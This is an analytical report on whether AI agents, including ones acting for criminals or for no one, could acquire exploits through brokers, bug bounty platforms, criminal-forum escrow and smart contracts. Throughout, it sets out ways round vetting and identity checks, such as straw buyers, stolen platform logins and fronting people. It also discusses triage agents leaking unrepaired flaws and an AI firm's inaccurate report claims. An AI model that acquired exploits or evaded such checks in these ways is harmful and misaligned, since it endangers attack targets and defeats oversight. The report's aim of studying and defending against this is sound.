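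Middlemen have a financial reason to keep researchers and final customers apart. A former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher might sell a bug for $100,000 and the final customer might pay $750,000 to $1 million for it. If the two dealt directly, they could share the difference. Netragard's contract did not require the company to name its exploit developers, and it barred customers from recruiting them for a year after the contract ended. The same secrecy makes it hard for a broker to check the final customer, even if it wants to.

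Selling the same exploit to several customers increases the risk that it will reach someone the broker would have refused. Toropov charged about three times as much for exclusive rights, which suggests that he expected to sell non-exclusive exploits repeatedly. Suppose a broker sells an exploit to ten carefully vetted customers, and each has a 5% chance of passing it to such a buyer. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one customer will do so is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), compared with 5% for a single customer.

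An agent could buy a resold exploit without deceiving the original broker, for example from a third or fourth seller who never promised anyone to be careful. A straw buyer, by contrast, intends from the start to hand over the exploit and must lie if the broker asks. A contract that forbids resale gives the broker a claim against a straw buyer, but the broker has to discover the resale first. Theft also bypasses vetting, as when Peter Williams stole his employer's exploits and sold them to Operation Zero.

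Partnerships between respectable companies can also put an intermediary between a broker and the people who use its exploits. In 2026, NDAY Security announced that it would build Crowdfense's feed of n-day exploits into its own product for "select customers". NDAY, not Crowdfense, now selects those customers. It may vet them well, and n-day exploits are less sensitive than zero-days.

Resellers, like brokers, risk losing their government customers if a criminal gang draws attention to an exploit they sold. That risk restrains them most with expensive exploit chains for phones, and much less with a $50,000 router exploit that a dozen people already have.

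### A shared attestation standard

A shared standard could require every buyer to state in a signed attestation who will use the exploit, which official approved the purchase and whether the buyer may resell it. The seller could check the attestation and keep it. Each reseller would have to collect a new one from its own customer and send a copy back up the chain of sellers. Arms exporters use end-user certificates in much the same way.

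People in the trade have asked for something similar. Crowdfense complains in its slides that people trade "highly dangerous goods" without assessing the risks, and offers to help define a common standard. Netragard wanted rules that hold the final buyer accountable, as American gun laws do. Neither suggested asking whether a person had made the decision to buy. The Pall Mall Process's 2025 code of practice puts resellers, distributors, brokers and system integrators into one category. Roberts and colleagues think it doesn't take enough account of what each of them does, and a standard that treated them alike could easily fail to cover the point at which an exploit changes hands.

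The main benefit of such a standard would be to make it harder for brokers to claim they didn't know who would end up with their exploits. Netragard, for example, would have held either Hacking Team's client list or a false statement signed by Hacking Team.

The standard would be less effective against AI agents. A company's agent may have authority to sign documents, so a valid signature wouldn't prove that a person had read them. The seller would still have to call the named official independently and ask about that particular order. Governments that hide their targets from vendors are also unlikely to let a chain of middlemen share a list of their purchases. A trusted body could hold the records and tell sellers only whether a buyer had a valid record, but it would be an attractive target for hostile intelligence services.

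DeSombre Bernsen proposes a broker sponsored by the American government and housed in a publicly funded research centre. She wants to make buying quicker and cheaper, but sellers would also need to verify only one official buyer instead of several layers of middlemen. This could work well for sales to the United States, though it would not help a researcher judge an offer from anyone else.

### Which agents vetting would catch

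Vetting probably works best against an AI agent that acts for no one and worst against one that acts for an honest firm. How well it works depends as much on the seller as on the buyer.

| Buyer | Broker that sells only to governments | Marketplace that meets its buyers | Researcher or reseller who asks little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal's agent | Refuses, unless a corrupt official or a reseller helps | May accept a straw buyer with a real business | Probably sells |
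| Honest security firm's agent | Refuses the firm, whoever placed the order | Probably sells if it has already approved the firm | Probably sells |
| Agent with no principal | Refuses | Refuses, unless a person attends the meetings for it | May sell |

The first column is reassuring only while people make the purchasing decisions. If a defence ministry let an AI agent choose and order exploits, a government-only broker would have no reason to object, and an order that nobody at the ministry wanted would look like any other. How reassuring the second column is depends on how often the marketplace renews its checks, since having met an account holder at a dinner in 2025 is little evidence of who is using the account in 2027.

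An audit could test this without deception. The auditor would take a broker's last 50 sales and ask each customer, through a contact the auditor had found independently, to name the person who approved the purchase. If a customer had resold an exploit, the auditor would trace it to the last holder. If the auditor could find a responsible person for 48 of the 50 direct sales but for only half of the resold exploits, regulators should concentrate on resale. Government customers would probably cooperate only with an auditor who had a security clearance.

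A test purchase would be more direct. Testers could get the agreement of a broker's owners and, without telling its sales staff, try to buy through an agent with no person behind it, an agent using an approved customer's account, and a straw buyer. The test would stop before the broker delivered anything. Human strangers should make the same requests for comparison, because a broker that turns away every stranger has not shown that it can recognise an agent.

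A few refusals would not prove much, because a broker that turned away 20 test buyers in a row could still have a failure rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Few brokers get enough new customers for 20 fake ones to go unnoticed, so testers would have to spread the attempts over several firms. Testers should try the approved account first, because a single success there would show that a broker can know its customer well and still sell to an agent.

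## What an agent could gain from bug bounty platforms

Bug bounty platforms serve customers who want to fix flaws, unlike exploit brokers, whose customers want to use them. A bank that runs a bounty programme normally learns only about holes in its own website. An AI agent can't order a way into that bank from the platform. It could still try to get reports meant for the bank, through a leak or by posing as a platform customer. It could also earn bounties and spend the money on a criminal forum.

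Few people see a bug report before the flaw is fixed. According to GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, HackerOne's staff usually read each report first, work with the researcher to confirm the flaw, and then pass it to GitLab, a code host. Researchers can't easily sell the same flaw twice. GitHub, another code host, pays nothing for a flaw that the finder has already disclosed to a third party, such as a broker.

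### Posing as a customer

An impostor might sign up as a customer, list someone else's systems and wait for researchers to report flaws in them. To prevent this, a platform has to check that the customer controls each system on the list. Checking that the company is legally registered isn't enough, since it may have no connection with the website it wants tested.

HackerOne and its rival Bugcrowd publish detailed identity rules, but these cover the researchers who submit reports, not the organisations that receive them, so they don't show whether an impostor could pose as one of those organisations. A platform can easily check that a customer controls a website by asking them to publish a code on it. Checking that a customer makes a product such as a firewall is harder. Thousands of companies run the product but only its maker can repair it, so the platform would have to contact the maker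 independently.

The cost and the risk of exposure should deter most impostors. AWS Marketplace lists a 12-month HackerOne contract at $500,000, enough to buy five firewall exploits at the price Crowdfense was offering researchers in early 2026. Cheaper programmes exist, but an impostor would also have to pay bounties, get the reports past the platform's staff, and hope no researcher recognised the real owner.

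Stealing a real customer's login looks more practical, and would let an agent read the open reports about that customer. Some reports stay open for a long time. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* (June 2025) states that about 45% of the flaws the company had reported through HackerOne were still awaiting resolution. An organisation that runs a programme should protect these accounts as carefully as its administrators' accounts.

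### Reports that leak before repair

In 2022, a HackerOne employee took other people's vulnerability reports and tried to profit from them. The employee had access to the company's vulnerability database from 4 April to 23 June and contacted seven customers outside the platform, according to The Stack. TechTarget reports that the employee resubmitted flaws to customers that had already received them, hoping for a second bounty. The employee also created a false HackerOne account and collected bounties in a handful of cases, The Hacker News (2022) reported.

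On 22 June, a customer complained to HackerOne about an intimidating message from someone called "rzlr". The customer doubted that it was a coincidence, although researchers often find the same flaw independently. HackerOne's investigators checked their logs and found that only one employee had opened every report in question, according to Dark Reading's *HackerOne Employee Fired for Stealing and Selling Bug Reports for Personal Gain*. The employee's access ended the next day.

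The employee offered the flaws to customers who already had the original reports and so were the people most likely to notice. If the employee had sold the reports to an attacker instead, customers would have had no duplicates to complain about, and HackerOne might have had no reason to search its logs. The logs can identify a thief once somebody complains, but the case is weak evidence that a leak would be discovered without a complaint.

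A leaked bug report would have helped a 2025 agent a great deal. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) collected 40 flaws from 25 open-source systems whose owners had paid bounties for them. OpenAI's Codex tool, running the o3 model, succeeded at 12.5% of the tasks in which it had to find a flaw in the code and prove it with a working exploit. It succeeded at 47.5% when it also received details of a particular flaw, much as a leaked report would provide. The comparison isn't exact, because the second task also came with a program that defined what the exploit had to do. Newer models need less help with public code, so a leaked report is now most valuable for systems an agent can't examine.

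AI has also taken over more of the work on reports since 2022. According to *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), HackerOne's own agents now process close to half of all submissions, closing spam, duplicates and other clear-cut cases. HackerOne (2026) says that Amazon Web Services and Anthropic run the models, and promises that neither company keeps the data or trains on it.

By default, HackerOne's agents need human oversight for sensitive actions such as paying a bounty. But they have to read reports to sort them, so a rule about payments wouldn't stop a misbehaving agent from learning about an unrepaired flaw. Limiting where the agent can send information would be the more important safeguard.

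### Income and practice

In June 2025, the company XBOW's software, also called XBOW, reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking, an early sign that an AI system could compete for bounties. HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins confirmed in The Star's *One of the best hackers in the US is an AI bot* (2025) that no company's AI product had done so before. The software then ranked first worldwide for the second quarter, according to *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025).

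XBOW's reports were less lucrative than its ranking suggests, because the ranking measures reputation. It had submitted nearly 1,060 reports by June. Organisations had fixed 130 of the flaws and accepted another 303, mostly through vulnerability disclosure programmes, which invite reports but don't necessarily pay for them. Another 208 were duplicates, and organisations classed 209 as informative, often because their rules excluded that kind of flaw. XBOW wrote that programme owners had confirmed every submission as a real security issue, which is inconsistent with these figures.

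XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, said in CyberScoop's 2025 article *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* that the bounties had so far brought in less than the system cost to run. XBOW also relied on people to choose its targets and to check its findings before submission, as HackerOne required.

BountyBench, which Zhang and colleagues announced in May 2025 with results for five agents, supports the same conclusion. A later version of the paper tested eight agents on 40 flaws that had earned people between $10 and $30,485 each. The best agent at finding flaws found five, worth $3,720 in total. Agents were much better at repairing flaws that were described to them, and the best set of repairs was worth $14,422.

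The best AI-assisted work now earns far more. Google paid XBOW $250,000 for its 2026 Chrome chain, about six times what XBOW spent on model charges. Most rewards are smaller. Hacktron used Claude to get into OpenAI employees' accounts and reach an internal code repository, and OpenAI paid it $6,500 (Waqas, 2026, *Cybersecurity Startup Uses Claude AI to Hack OpenAI, Earns $6,500 Bug Bounty*). OpenAI has since raised its top reward to nearly $172,000 (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*).

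An agent would need 13 rewards of $6,500 to afford the $80,000 Joomla exploit that Positive Technologies found for sale. One reward like XBOW's would easily cover the price, but an agent that can build a Chrome chain can probably find its own flaw in Joomla. Bounty income is more useful for buying things an agent can't build, such as a stolen login.

HackerOne's payouts rose 26% in the first half of 2026, but Lee says reports have risen by more than 100% since February. If reports doubled over the same half-year, the average payout per report fell by about 37% (1 − 1.26 ÷ 2). In a HackerOne survey that Zorz cites, 68% of researchers said AI had pushed them towards more complex flaws with higher bounties. Many now look for mistakes in how a business operates, such as a refund process that someone can abuse. HackerOne's CEO thinks AI is less reliable at finding these.

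Besides money, an agent's developer can gain useful training data, because organisations tell researchers which reports are valid. XBOW openly used HackerOne to test its system and collect material for improving its models. Bugcrowd cites attempts to train AI systems on its feedback as one reason for tightening its rules. A criminal could use the same kind of feedback to improve an agent meant for attacks, even without earning any bounties.

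### How AI-written reports changed the platforms

curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, had trouble with AI-written reports early on. In May 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, began asking everyone who reported a flaw whether they had used AI, and banned people who sent in what he considered AI slop. He had not yet seen a single valid report made with AI help, he wrote in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. According to LWN, reporters answered the question honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting to it. Bans didn't work well because people could open a new account the next day.

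AI-assisted reports improved, but bad ones kept arriving. According to Tsai in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew by January 2026 of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes. curl still stopped paying bounties at the end of that month because its developers could not keep up with the bad reports.

Other programmes became harder to enter. Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside a browser, received more than 30 reports between mid-December and mid-January, more than its security team could handle. It therefore set a minimum Signal, a HackerOne score that reflects the quality of a researcher's past reports (Node.js, *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*). In July, GitHub split its programme into a public scheme and a private one (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

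On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through the bounty programme for its open-source software, saying that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Splunk mentions two smaller companies, Superthread and Winston AI, that closed or paused their programmes.

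The platforms still allow AI, but they have mostly tried to hold people responsible for automated reports. HackerOne's *Welcome, Hackbots* set rules for "hackbots", its name for automated bug hunters. A hackbot may not operate fully autonomously "yet", a human expert must confirm each flaw before submission, and its operator is responsible for what it does. HackerOne's 2026 code of conduct likewise holds researchers responsible for their reports, whether a person or a tool wrote the first draft.

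Both big platforms then began checking identities before accepting reports to bounty programmes, Bugcrowd in May 2026 and HackerOne between July and September. They had already checked the people they paid, but someone who expected most reports to fail could send hundreds before a payment triggered a check. Bugcrowd also limits how many reports a poorly performing account can have under review at once.

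### Whether these checks would detect an agent

HackerOne's identity check requires a researcher to present a physical identity document and may also require a live selfie, according to Cyber Security News' *HackerOne Requires ID Verification for Bug Bounty Program Submissions*. The researcher must be the person named on the account's tax documents and must renew the check every year. According to Bugcrowd's *Verifying Your Identity*, its check requires both a government document and a live selfie, but researchers normally complete it only once.

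These checks confirm that a real person is attached to the account, but an agent could still choose the targets, find the flaws and write the reports for the rest of the year.

| Check | What the platform learns | Effect on an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document and selfie | A real person is attached to the account | Stops an agent that has nobody to vouch for it |
| Tax and sanctions checks | The platform can legally pay that person | Stops payment if the person is on a sanctions list or lives in a barred country |
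| CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software | Whoever sent the report passed the test | May stop simple automation, but a person can complete it for an agent |
| Minimum reputation score | The account's earlier reports were good | Little effect on an agent that finds real flaws |
| Limits and bans for poor reports | The account wastes reviewers' time | Little effect on an agent that finds real flaws |

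The controls in the last two rows favour a capable agent. Platforms built them to keep out people who submit many bad reports, and an agent that checks its work looks like a good researcher.

An agent working for an honest security firm would pass every check, because the firm's employees can verify their identities and review the agent's reports. The firm receives the money, so the agent can spend it only if the firm allows it. A criminal who isn't under sanctions could register themselves and let an agent do the work. An agent with no principal would need to recruit someone, and that person would receive the bounty and could keep it.

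Identity checks make it much harder to run many accounts. Someone who wanted 50 accounts to get round Bugcrowd's limits used to need little more than 50 email addresses, but now needs 50 people. The HackerOne employee's false account would also be harder to set up today. Neither platform requires an identity check for disclosure programmes, so an agent can still practise on them.

To detect an agent, a platform would need evidence about who did the work. Before paying a large bounty, its staff could call the account holder and ask how they found the flaw. Someone who had only lent their name would struggle to explain a chain of browser exploits. An honest researcher who had relied heavily on AI might struggle too, so staff should follow up a poor answer with more questions before refusing payment.

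### The Zero Day Initiative

Among organisations that buy flaws to get them repaired, TrendAI's Zero Day Initiative is the most like an exploit broker, because it insists on exclusive rights to the flaws it buys. The security company TippingPoint started it in 2005, and it now has more than 19,000 outside researchers.

According to Zero Day Initiative's *Frequently asked questions*, its staff first reproduce a reported flaw, which takes from a few days to a few weeks, and the researcher decides whether to accept their offer. The Initiative then gives the product's maker the full technical details and normally 120 days to produce a patch. If no patch is ready by then, the Initiative may publish a limited warning with advice on protection. It promises never to resell a flaw or use one to attack.

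TrendAI benefits because it can protect its customers before a patch exists. It writes filters that recognise attempts to use the flaw and adds them to its security products. It encrypts the filters and describes them vaguely so that customers can't work out what the flaw is. An agent that bought these products would get protection from an exploit but not the exploit itself, whereas Desired Effect also sells the exploit to some defenders.

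That secrecy matters more now that AI models can cheaply turn some patches into working exploits. A filter, like a patch, contains clues about the flaw, and customers receive it while every copy of the product is still vulnerable. The Initiative also publishes a list of upcoming advisories, with each maker's name and the date it learned of the flaw. The list is little help against a company with hundreds of products, but if a maker has only one, an agent can infer that searching that product would probably turn up a flaw.

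An agent could also try to sell flaws to the Initiative, which covers many products whose makers pay no bounties. It pays regular sellers more, and those at the highest level receive $5,000 for a flaw it values at $4,000. But the Initiative doesn't buy from anonymous sellers, because it needs to know whom it is paying and whether they are criminals. It also can't accept researchers living in Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan or Syria. It pays by bank transfer or posted cheque, so an agent with only a cryptocurrency wallet could not collect the money itself.

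## Whether escrow stops unknown buyers or helps them

On a criminal forum, an AI agent and an exploit seller may know nothing about each other except a username. Escrow lets them trade anyway by holding the buyer's money until the seller delivers. It protects both sides against cheating without anyone having to identify the buyer, so on the whole it helps unknown buyers. But it works only if whoever holds the money can tell a working exploit from a fake, and sellers may have other reasons to avoid strangers.

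### Paying before or after a test

A buyer who sees an exploit before paying may copy the code without paying, and a buyer who pays first may get a fake. Allodi (2017) warns in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, a study of a Russian criminal forum, that if sellers disclose too little in order to protect themselves, buyers can't judge what they are paying for and the market eventually collapses.

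Tsyrklevich found that some descriptions in the catalogue of one broker, Vulnerabilities Brokerage International, were specific enough for an outsider to go looking for the flaw. One concerned OpenPAM, a login component of some free operating systems. A decade ago, this search would have taken skill and a lot of spare time. An AI agent can now search open-source code with little effort, so it might gain more by using such descriptions to find flaws than by trying to buy the exploits.

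Ellis treats the value of a flaw as the payoff a buyer can expect from using it. If V is that value, P is the price and q is the chance that the goods are real, a buyer who pays unseen should buy only if q × V > P. In the earlier example of an exploit worth $100,000 and priced at $80,000, that meant a q above 80%. Now suppose the buyer can test the exploit before the seller gets the money. If the test and the escrow fee together cost T, and a share f of fakes pass the test, the buyer's average gain is:

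q × (V − P) − (1 − q) × f × P − T

The table uses the same exploit and assumes that T is $2,000.

| Terms | Average result if half the sellers are honest | Share of honest sellers needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Pay unseen | Lose $30,000 | 80% |
| Test that misses one fake in ten | Gain $4,000 | 36% |
| Test that catches every fake | Gain $8,000 | 10% |

A buyer with contacts in the trade can avoid most frauds by dealing only with sellers it knows. An AI agent without contacts has to buy from strangers, so it has more to gain from having the code tested first. But testing requires the seller to give someone the code before being paid.

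### Payment by instalments

Hacking Team's suppliers accepted that risk. In the deals Tsyrklevich describes, no third party held the money, and Hacking Team paid in stages after receiving and testing the exploit. It had three days to check that Vitaliy Toropov's first Flash exploit worked against the advertised targets, and then paid in three monthly instalments that would stop if somebody patched the flaw.

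Netragard's contract was similar. For exploits above $40,000, the buyer paid half upfront and the rest in two equal installments. The buyer paid proportionally less if a patch arrived before the last payment. In one deal, Vulnerabilities Brokerage International offered two weeks of testing, with half the price due upfront and the rest over four months.

These terms protected Hacking Team in April 2015, when it bought another Flash exploit from Toropov for $39,000. The flaw was patched within a month, and Toropov supplied a replacement for free. But instalments protect the buyer only until the last one is paid. The flaw behind Toropov's first exploit went unpatched for about 17 months, but if a patch had arrived in the fourth month, Hacking Team would already have paid in full.

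A test also needs an agreed standard. Hacking Team bought an Adobe Reader exploit through Netragard for $80,500 and found during testing that it did not work on 64-bit Windows 8.1. Netragard replied that the specification had never included Windows 8.1, and the developer offered to add it for another $30,000. An escrow holder would have had to understand the specification and rule for the seller, even though the exploit had failed on a system the buyer cared about.

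Buyers with technical staff can still make mistakes. Hacking Team appears to have bought a fake Microsoft Office exploit from LEO Impact Security, a company with questionable credentials. Tsyrklevich found no record of the price.

Toropov could safely send his code first because he knew the buyer. If Hacking Team had kept an exploit and refused to pay, he could have warned other developers, and the company was already short of suppliers. An agent using a new name could copy the code and disappear, so a sensible seller would not offer these terms to a stranger. The agent could offer to pay everything upfront, but it would then need to be 80% sure it could trust the seller.

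### A forum member who holds the money

With forum escrow, the seller typically has to trust a third person instead of the buyer. The buyer sends the money to a forum member whom both sides accept, and the seller delivers the exploit. The member releases the money if the buyer is satisfied. If the buyer and seller disagree, the member or the forum's administrators decide.

Allodi joined a Russian forum under a false identity and studied its trade from July 2010 to April 2017. Most sellers used the forum's escrow service, and the administrators systematically punished cheats, whom members call "rippers". The data cover 89 exploits, sold in 38 packages by 22 sellers.

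Nearly all of these exploits were for publicly known flaws, so a seller could describe one by giving the flaw's public reference number. The buyer could then look up the flaw and check, without seeing the code, that it could do what the seller promised. In a sample of 19 adverts, Allodi found signs of a sale for five of the nine that gave reference numbers, but for only one of the five that did not describe the flaw at all. The only zero-day advert attracted 44 replies but showed no sign of a sale.

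The numbers are small, but newer research also suggests that forum buyers want exploits for older flaws. Trend Micro's *AI時代に古い脆弱性のリスクが増大* found that about 70% of the exploits requested on criminal forums were for flaws more than two years old. Trend Micro attributes this to the large number of systems that remain unpatched. Buyers may also prefer these exploits because they are easier to check.

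Renting is another way around the problem. Some sellers in Allodi's study rented out exploit kits, which are web servers that attack visitors' computers and install whatever program the customer supplies. The seller keeps the exploits on the server, so the customer does not need a copy. The customer can try the kit for a week and stop paying if it fails. Renting a kit costs $150 to $2,000, assuming a typical rental of two to three weeks.

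The forum Allodi studied shows that escrow can support a lasting criminal market, but it is weaker evidence about zero-days. A standalone package cost about $3,000 on average and never more than $8,000. Allodi needed about six months to build a profile that the forum would accept. A seller who had put in similar time would be foolish to lose that profile by cheating a buyer out of $3,000, but might risk it for $80,000. Allodi also excluded sellers whom the forum had banned or reported as cheats, so the data can't show how common fraud was.

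A deposit can make cheating less attractive at higher prices. Suppose an escrow holder catches 80% of fakes, and a seller who is caught loses a deposit. On an $80,000 sale, a cheat would gain $16,000 on average before any lost deposits (0.2 × $80,000), so a deposit above $20,000 would make cheating unprofitable (0.8 × $20,000 = $16,000). Few sellers of a $3,000 exploit would tie up that much money.

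If a seller has not made a large deposit, buyers look at the seller's record. ZeroFox's threat report *The Underground Economist* (2026) gives examples from February 2026. A seller of stolen documents had 107 posts, 12 positive reactions and at least one completed sale through escrow, which ZeroFox took as signs that the offer was probably real. Another seller, whom ZeroFox describes as vetted, wanted $80,000 for a zero-day in the email software Kerio Connect and would give details only in private messages. A third account was new, had no reputation, and offered sample documents through links that did not work.

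A seller with a record of honest sales can still break promises later. Escrow usually ends when the buyer accepts the goods. A seller who promised exclusive rights can then sell another copy the next day, and the first buyer may never find out.

### What sellers advertise, and at what price

BI.ZONE's study of zero-day adverts from January to October 2026 is a more recent source on this market, though it mainly covers what sellers say. According to Antipov, 34% of the adverts described exploits that needed no login, and 44% concerned systems that anyone can reach from the internet. One seller offered a tool for taking over a Google account after a single click. Another claimed they could stop Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, from receiving updates while it still appeared to be working. Nobody has independently confirmed these claims.

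An escrow holder could check the Defender tool on an ordinary computer. Testing the Google exploit would be riskier because the attempt would pass through Google's own systems, where Google might notice it and fix the flaw, making the exploit useless.

CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026) reports that 77% of the flaws cybercriminals advertised for sale never received a public description. Most of these may be real and still secret, or many may never have existed. On the pessimistic assumption that only the other 23% were real, a buyer of the $80,000 exploit would lose money by paying without testing it first, or by relying on a test that missed one fake in ten. The buyer would profit only with a nearly perfect test.

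Some deals closed in less than six hours. Unless they already knew the sellers, those buyers probably did much less checking than Hacking Team, which negotiated three days of testing in one deal and two weeks in another. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a closed advert led to a sale. When the advert for stolen documents disappeared after about four days, ZeroFox inferred that the seller had probably found a buyer, but sellers can delete adverts for other reasons. In The Iskandarian's *Kaspersky*, Anna Pavlovskaya, an analyst at the security company Kaspersky, says that a significant share of deals probably happen in private.

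Quick deals would suit an agent that can test code within minutes. Human buyers sometimes lose exploits by being slow. Hacking Team, for example, spent so long discussing a $105,000 Firefox exploit that the broker sold it to someone else.

A price far below the market rate can help a buyer spot a fraud. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026) records an advert from April for an exploit chain against iPhones. The seller claimed that it worked through Safari or iMessage, escaped the sandbox, gave access to messages and saved passwords, and succeeded 95% of the time on clean installations. The asking price was $17,000 for exclusive rights, or $900 to $3,000 for a shared copy. According to TrendAI, Crowdfense was offering researchers $2.5 million to $3.5 million for a full Safari chain in early 2026, at least 147 times the advert's exclusive price.

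Some sellers can't go to a respectable broker, perhaps because they stole the exploit or live in a country under sanctions. But even Peter Williams, who sold stolen exploits to a Russian broker, received an average of about $160,000 each. The seller of the iPhone chain was probably lying about what it could do, or about having it.

An agent that followed the buyer's rule mechanically might still pay. If it valued a real chain at $2.5 million, a price of $17,000 would look worthwhile as long as the chance of getting one was above 0.7%. Writing an advert takes almost no effort, so fraudsters could post hundreds of similar offers and collect from every agent that reasoned this way. The agent needs to lower its estimate of q when a price is suspiciously good and refuse to pay without a test.

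An advert with a higher asking price isn't necessarily more trustworthy. Kaspersky's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero day vulnerabilities* reports that someone offered an alleged Microsoft Outlook zero-day for nearly $2 million in May 2024. In early 2026, Crowdfense offered $300,000 for an exploit that runs code through Outlook. The two exploits may have differed, but buyers have reason to question a seller who asks for more than six times a broker's price.

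The terms of sale can reveal more. In February 2026, a seller asked $100,000 in cryptocurrency for an exploit against OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, and promised a live demonstration "upon payment", although a buyer needs the demonstration before paying. HEAL Security (2026) adds that no matching thefts had appeared on the blockchain, where anyone could have seen them. If a seller offering such terms refused escrow, a buyer would have a good reason not to buy.

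### Payment by code

A forum's escrow holder can steal the money, favour a friend or get arrested. A smart contract avoids these risks by paying automatically when somebody supplies the right proof. *The Ring of Gyges* (Juels, Kosba and Shi, 2016) explores criminal uses of such contracts, including paying for stolen cryptographic keys. A key suits this kind of sale because a program can check mathematically that it matches the victim's public key.

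Other crimes also leave evidence that a program can check. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) describes contracts that bribe validators, the computers that approve transactions on a blockchain. Each contract checks digital signatures to confirm that a validator did what the briber wanted, then pays. The researchers built working versions and found the running costs negligible. They suggest that further cryptography could hide who took part and how much they received, but left that for later work.

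Most crimes are harder to verify. Allen and colleagues imagine a smart contract that offers a reward for vandalising the Washington Monument. The vandal's proof might be photographs or news reports, which an ordinary smart contract can't interpret. An AI model might be able to judge them, and Allen and colleagues warn that adding AI to smart contracts could greatly expand their criminal uses.

A firewall exploit falls in between. An AI judge could run it against a copy of the firewall and see whether it worked, much as a forum's escrow holder might. But the judge would have to see the exploit, so the seller would need to trust whoever ran the judge not to keep a copy. The judge would also be running malicious code, and a dishonest seller could include an attack on the judge's own computer to make it report a success.

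A seller might instead prove that an exploit works without revealing it. *Extorsionware* (2022) describes a simple version, in which an attacker finds a flaw in a company's smart contract and demands a ransom for explaining it. The attacker announces a day and time, and at that moment makes the contract do something it shouldn't, such as sending $1,000 to a stranger. The company learns that the attacker controls the contract but not how. The secret may not last long, because anyone can study the transaction on a public blockchain and try to work out what happened.

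A zero-knowledge proof is a stronger method. It is a mathematical proof that convinces someone a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In principle, an exploit sale could use one like this:

1. The buyer and seller agree on a program, its exact version and what the exploit must do to it.
2. The seller encrypts the exploit and sends the buyer the locked file, along with a proof that the file contains an exploit that meets the agreed terms. The proof also ties the key for the file to a short code, a kind of fingerprint.
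3. The buyer checks the proof and puts the money into a smart contract, which will pay the seller for publishing the key that matches the fingerprint.
4. The seller publishes the key and gets the money, and the buyer unlocks the file. If the seller does nothing before a deadline, the buyer gets the money back.

Everyone can see the published key, but only the buyer has the file it opens. Neither side has to trust the other or a middleman, and neither learns the other's name.

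Step 2 is the hard part, because the seller has to express the target's behaviour in mathematical form, down to the individual instructions that the exploit uses. This is more realistic for a small open-source program than for an iPhone, where an exploit chain passes through the browser, the sandbox and the core of the operating system. The proof would also apply only to the agreed version. It couldn't show that the exploit would still work after an update, or that the seller hadn't already sold it to other buyers.

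The contract may also have flaws, as someone alleged about the code that held Molt Road's tokens. For now, an agent trying to buy a zero-day for a firewall or phone is more likely to need a human escrow holder.

### What still keeps strangers out

*An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) notes that parties to escrow outside criminal markets typically can't be anonymous, because each may need to take the other to court. Criminals can't go to court, so forum escrow doesn't require the parties to identify themselves and relies on the money and the threat of a ban. An AI agent can supply the money as well as a person can.

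Sellers and forum administrators may still refuse a stranger, mostly because they fear the police. The forum Allodi studied began checking applicants' backgrounds after Russian authorities arrested a prominent member in 2013. An agent with a new account and a large budget looks much like an undercover officer, and escrow won't reassure a seller who suspects one, because it secures payment without reducing the risk of arrest.

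These checks are meant to catch police and frauds, not AI agents. Allodi, a researcher, got past them with a false identity, which suggests that a patient impostor can get in. This took six months, but an agent would need little besides time, and it could write to several forums in good Russian while it waited. The forum had also relaxed its checks by 2017.

A criminal's agent may not have to wait, because it can use an account the criminal built up over years. The honest security firm's agent has a budget but no history on the forum, so its purchase would probably fail if the seller required a history. An agent with no principal starts with neither a budget nor a history, though it might take over an account that another agent has abandoned.

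Deposits are a poor defence against agents. They keep out people who have no money and frauds who expect to lose the deposit, but an agent that can afford an $80,000 exploit can probably afford a deposit too, and it gets the deposit back if it pays for the exploit.

The escrow holder could do more. Someone who handles every large sale on a forum might notice that a buyer answers within seconds at all hours, or never asks the questions that other buyers ask. But it is unclear why the holder would care. If the holder earns a fee on each sale, turning away a buyer whose money is already in the account means losing that fee, and the holder has reason to want buyers that pay promptly and test quickly.

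### What happens when police seize a forum

Seizing a forum removes its members' reasons to trust one another. Sellers lose the posts and completed sales that made them look reliable, and buyers may lose any money in escrow. One forum that was seized, RAMP, had opened in July 2021 after two older forums banned the promotion of ransomware. Its administrator, who used the name Stallman, confirmed the takedown and said it had destroyed years of work. Tammy Harper, a researcher at the security company Flare, said that criminal groups were reportedly moving to another forum and that such moves are often chaotic.

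The fear of a seizure also makes escrow less valuable before one happens. In the earlier example, half the sellers were honest, the test missed one fake in ten, and the buyer gained $4,000 on average. If there is a 5% chance that the police or a dishonest escrow holder will take the $80,000 during the deal, the buyer loses about $4,000 on average, which cancels the gain.

But a seizure may hurt established criminals more than it hurts an agent. On a new forum, a seller with ten years of honest dealing may have trouble proving it, and an agent that joins in the first week has as much history there as anyone else. Administrators who need members quickly may also check them less carefully. On the other hand, the most careful sellers know that the police may be running the new forum or reading its messages, so they may stay away and deal only with people they already know. That would leave strangers,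 including agents, with the less careful sellers and the frauds.

Records from a seized forum could show which effect is larger. Investigators could compare how often sellers refused buyers with new accounts, and how often the goods were fake, when those buyers offered to use escrow and when they didn't. They could also check whether these rates changed after an earlier seizure. If sellers regularly accepted new accounts once the money was in escrow, an agent would need little more than a wallet to buy from them.

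## How ransomware services and access sellers choose their customers

Ransomware operators have more reason than most criminal sellers to check who their customers, called affiliates, are. Operators depend on affiliates for income, and an affiliate secretly working for the police can expose the whole business. But a leak in 2025 showed that one of the best-known operators had been admitting strangers as affiliates for $777.

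### Who does what, and who gets paid

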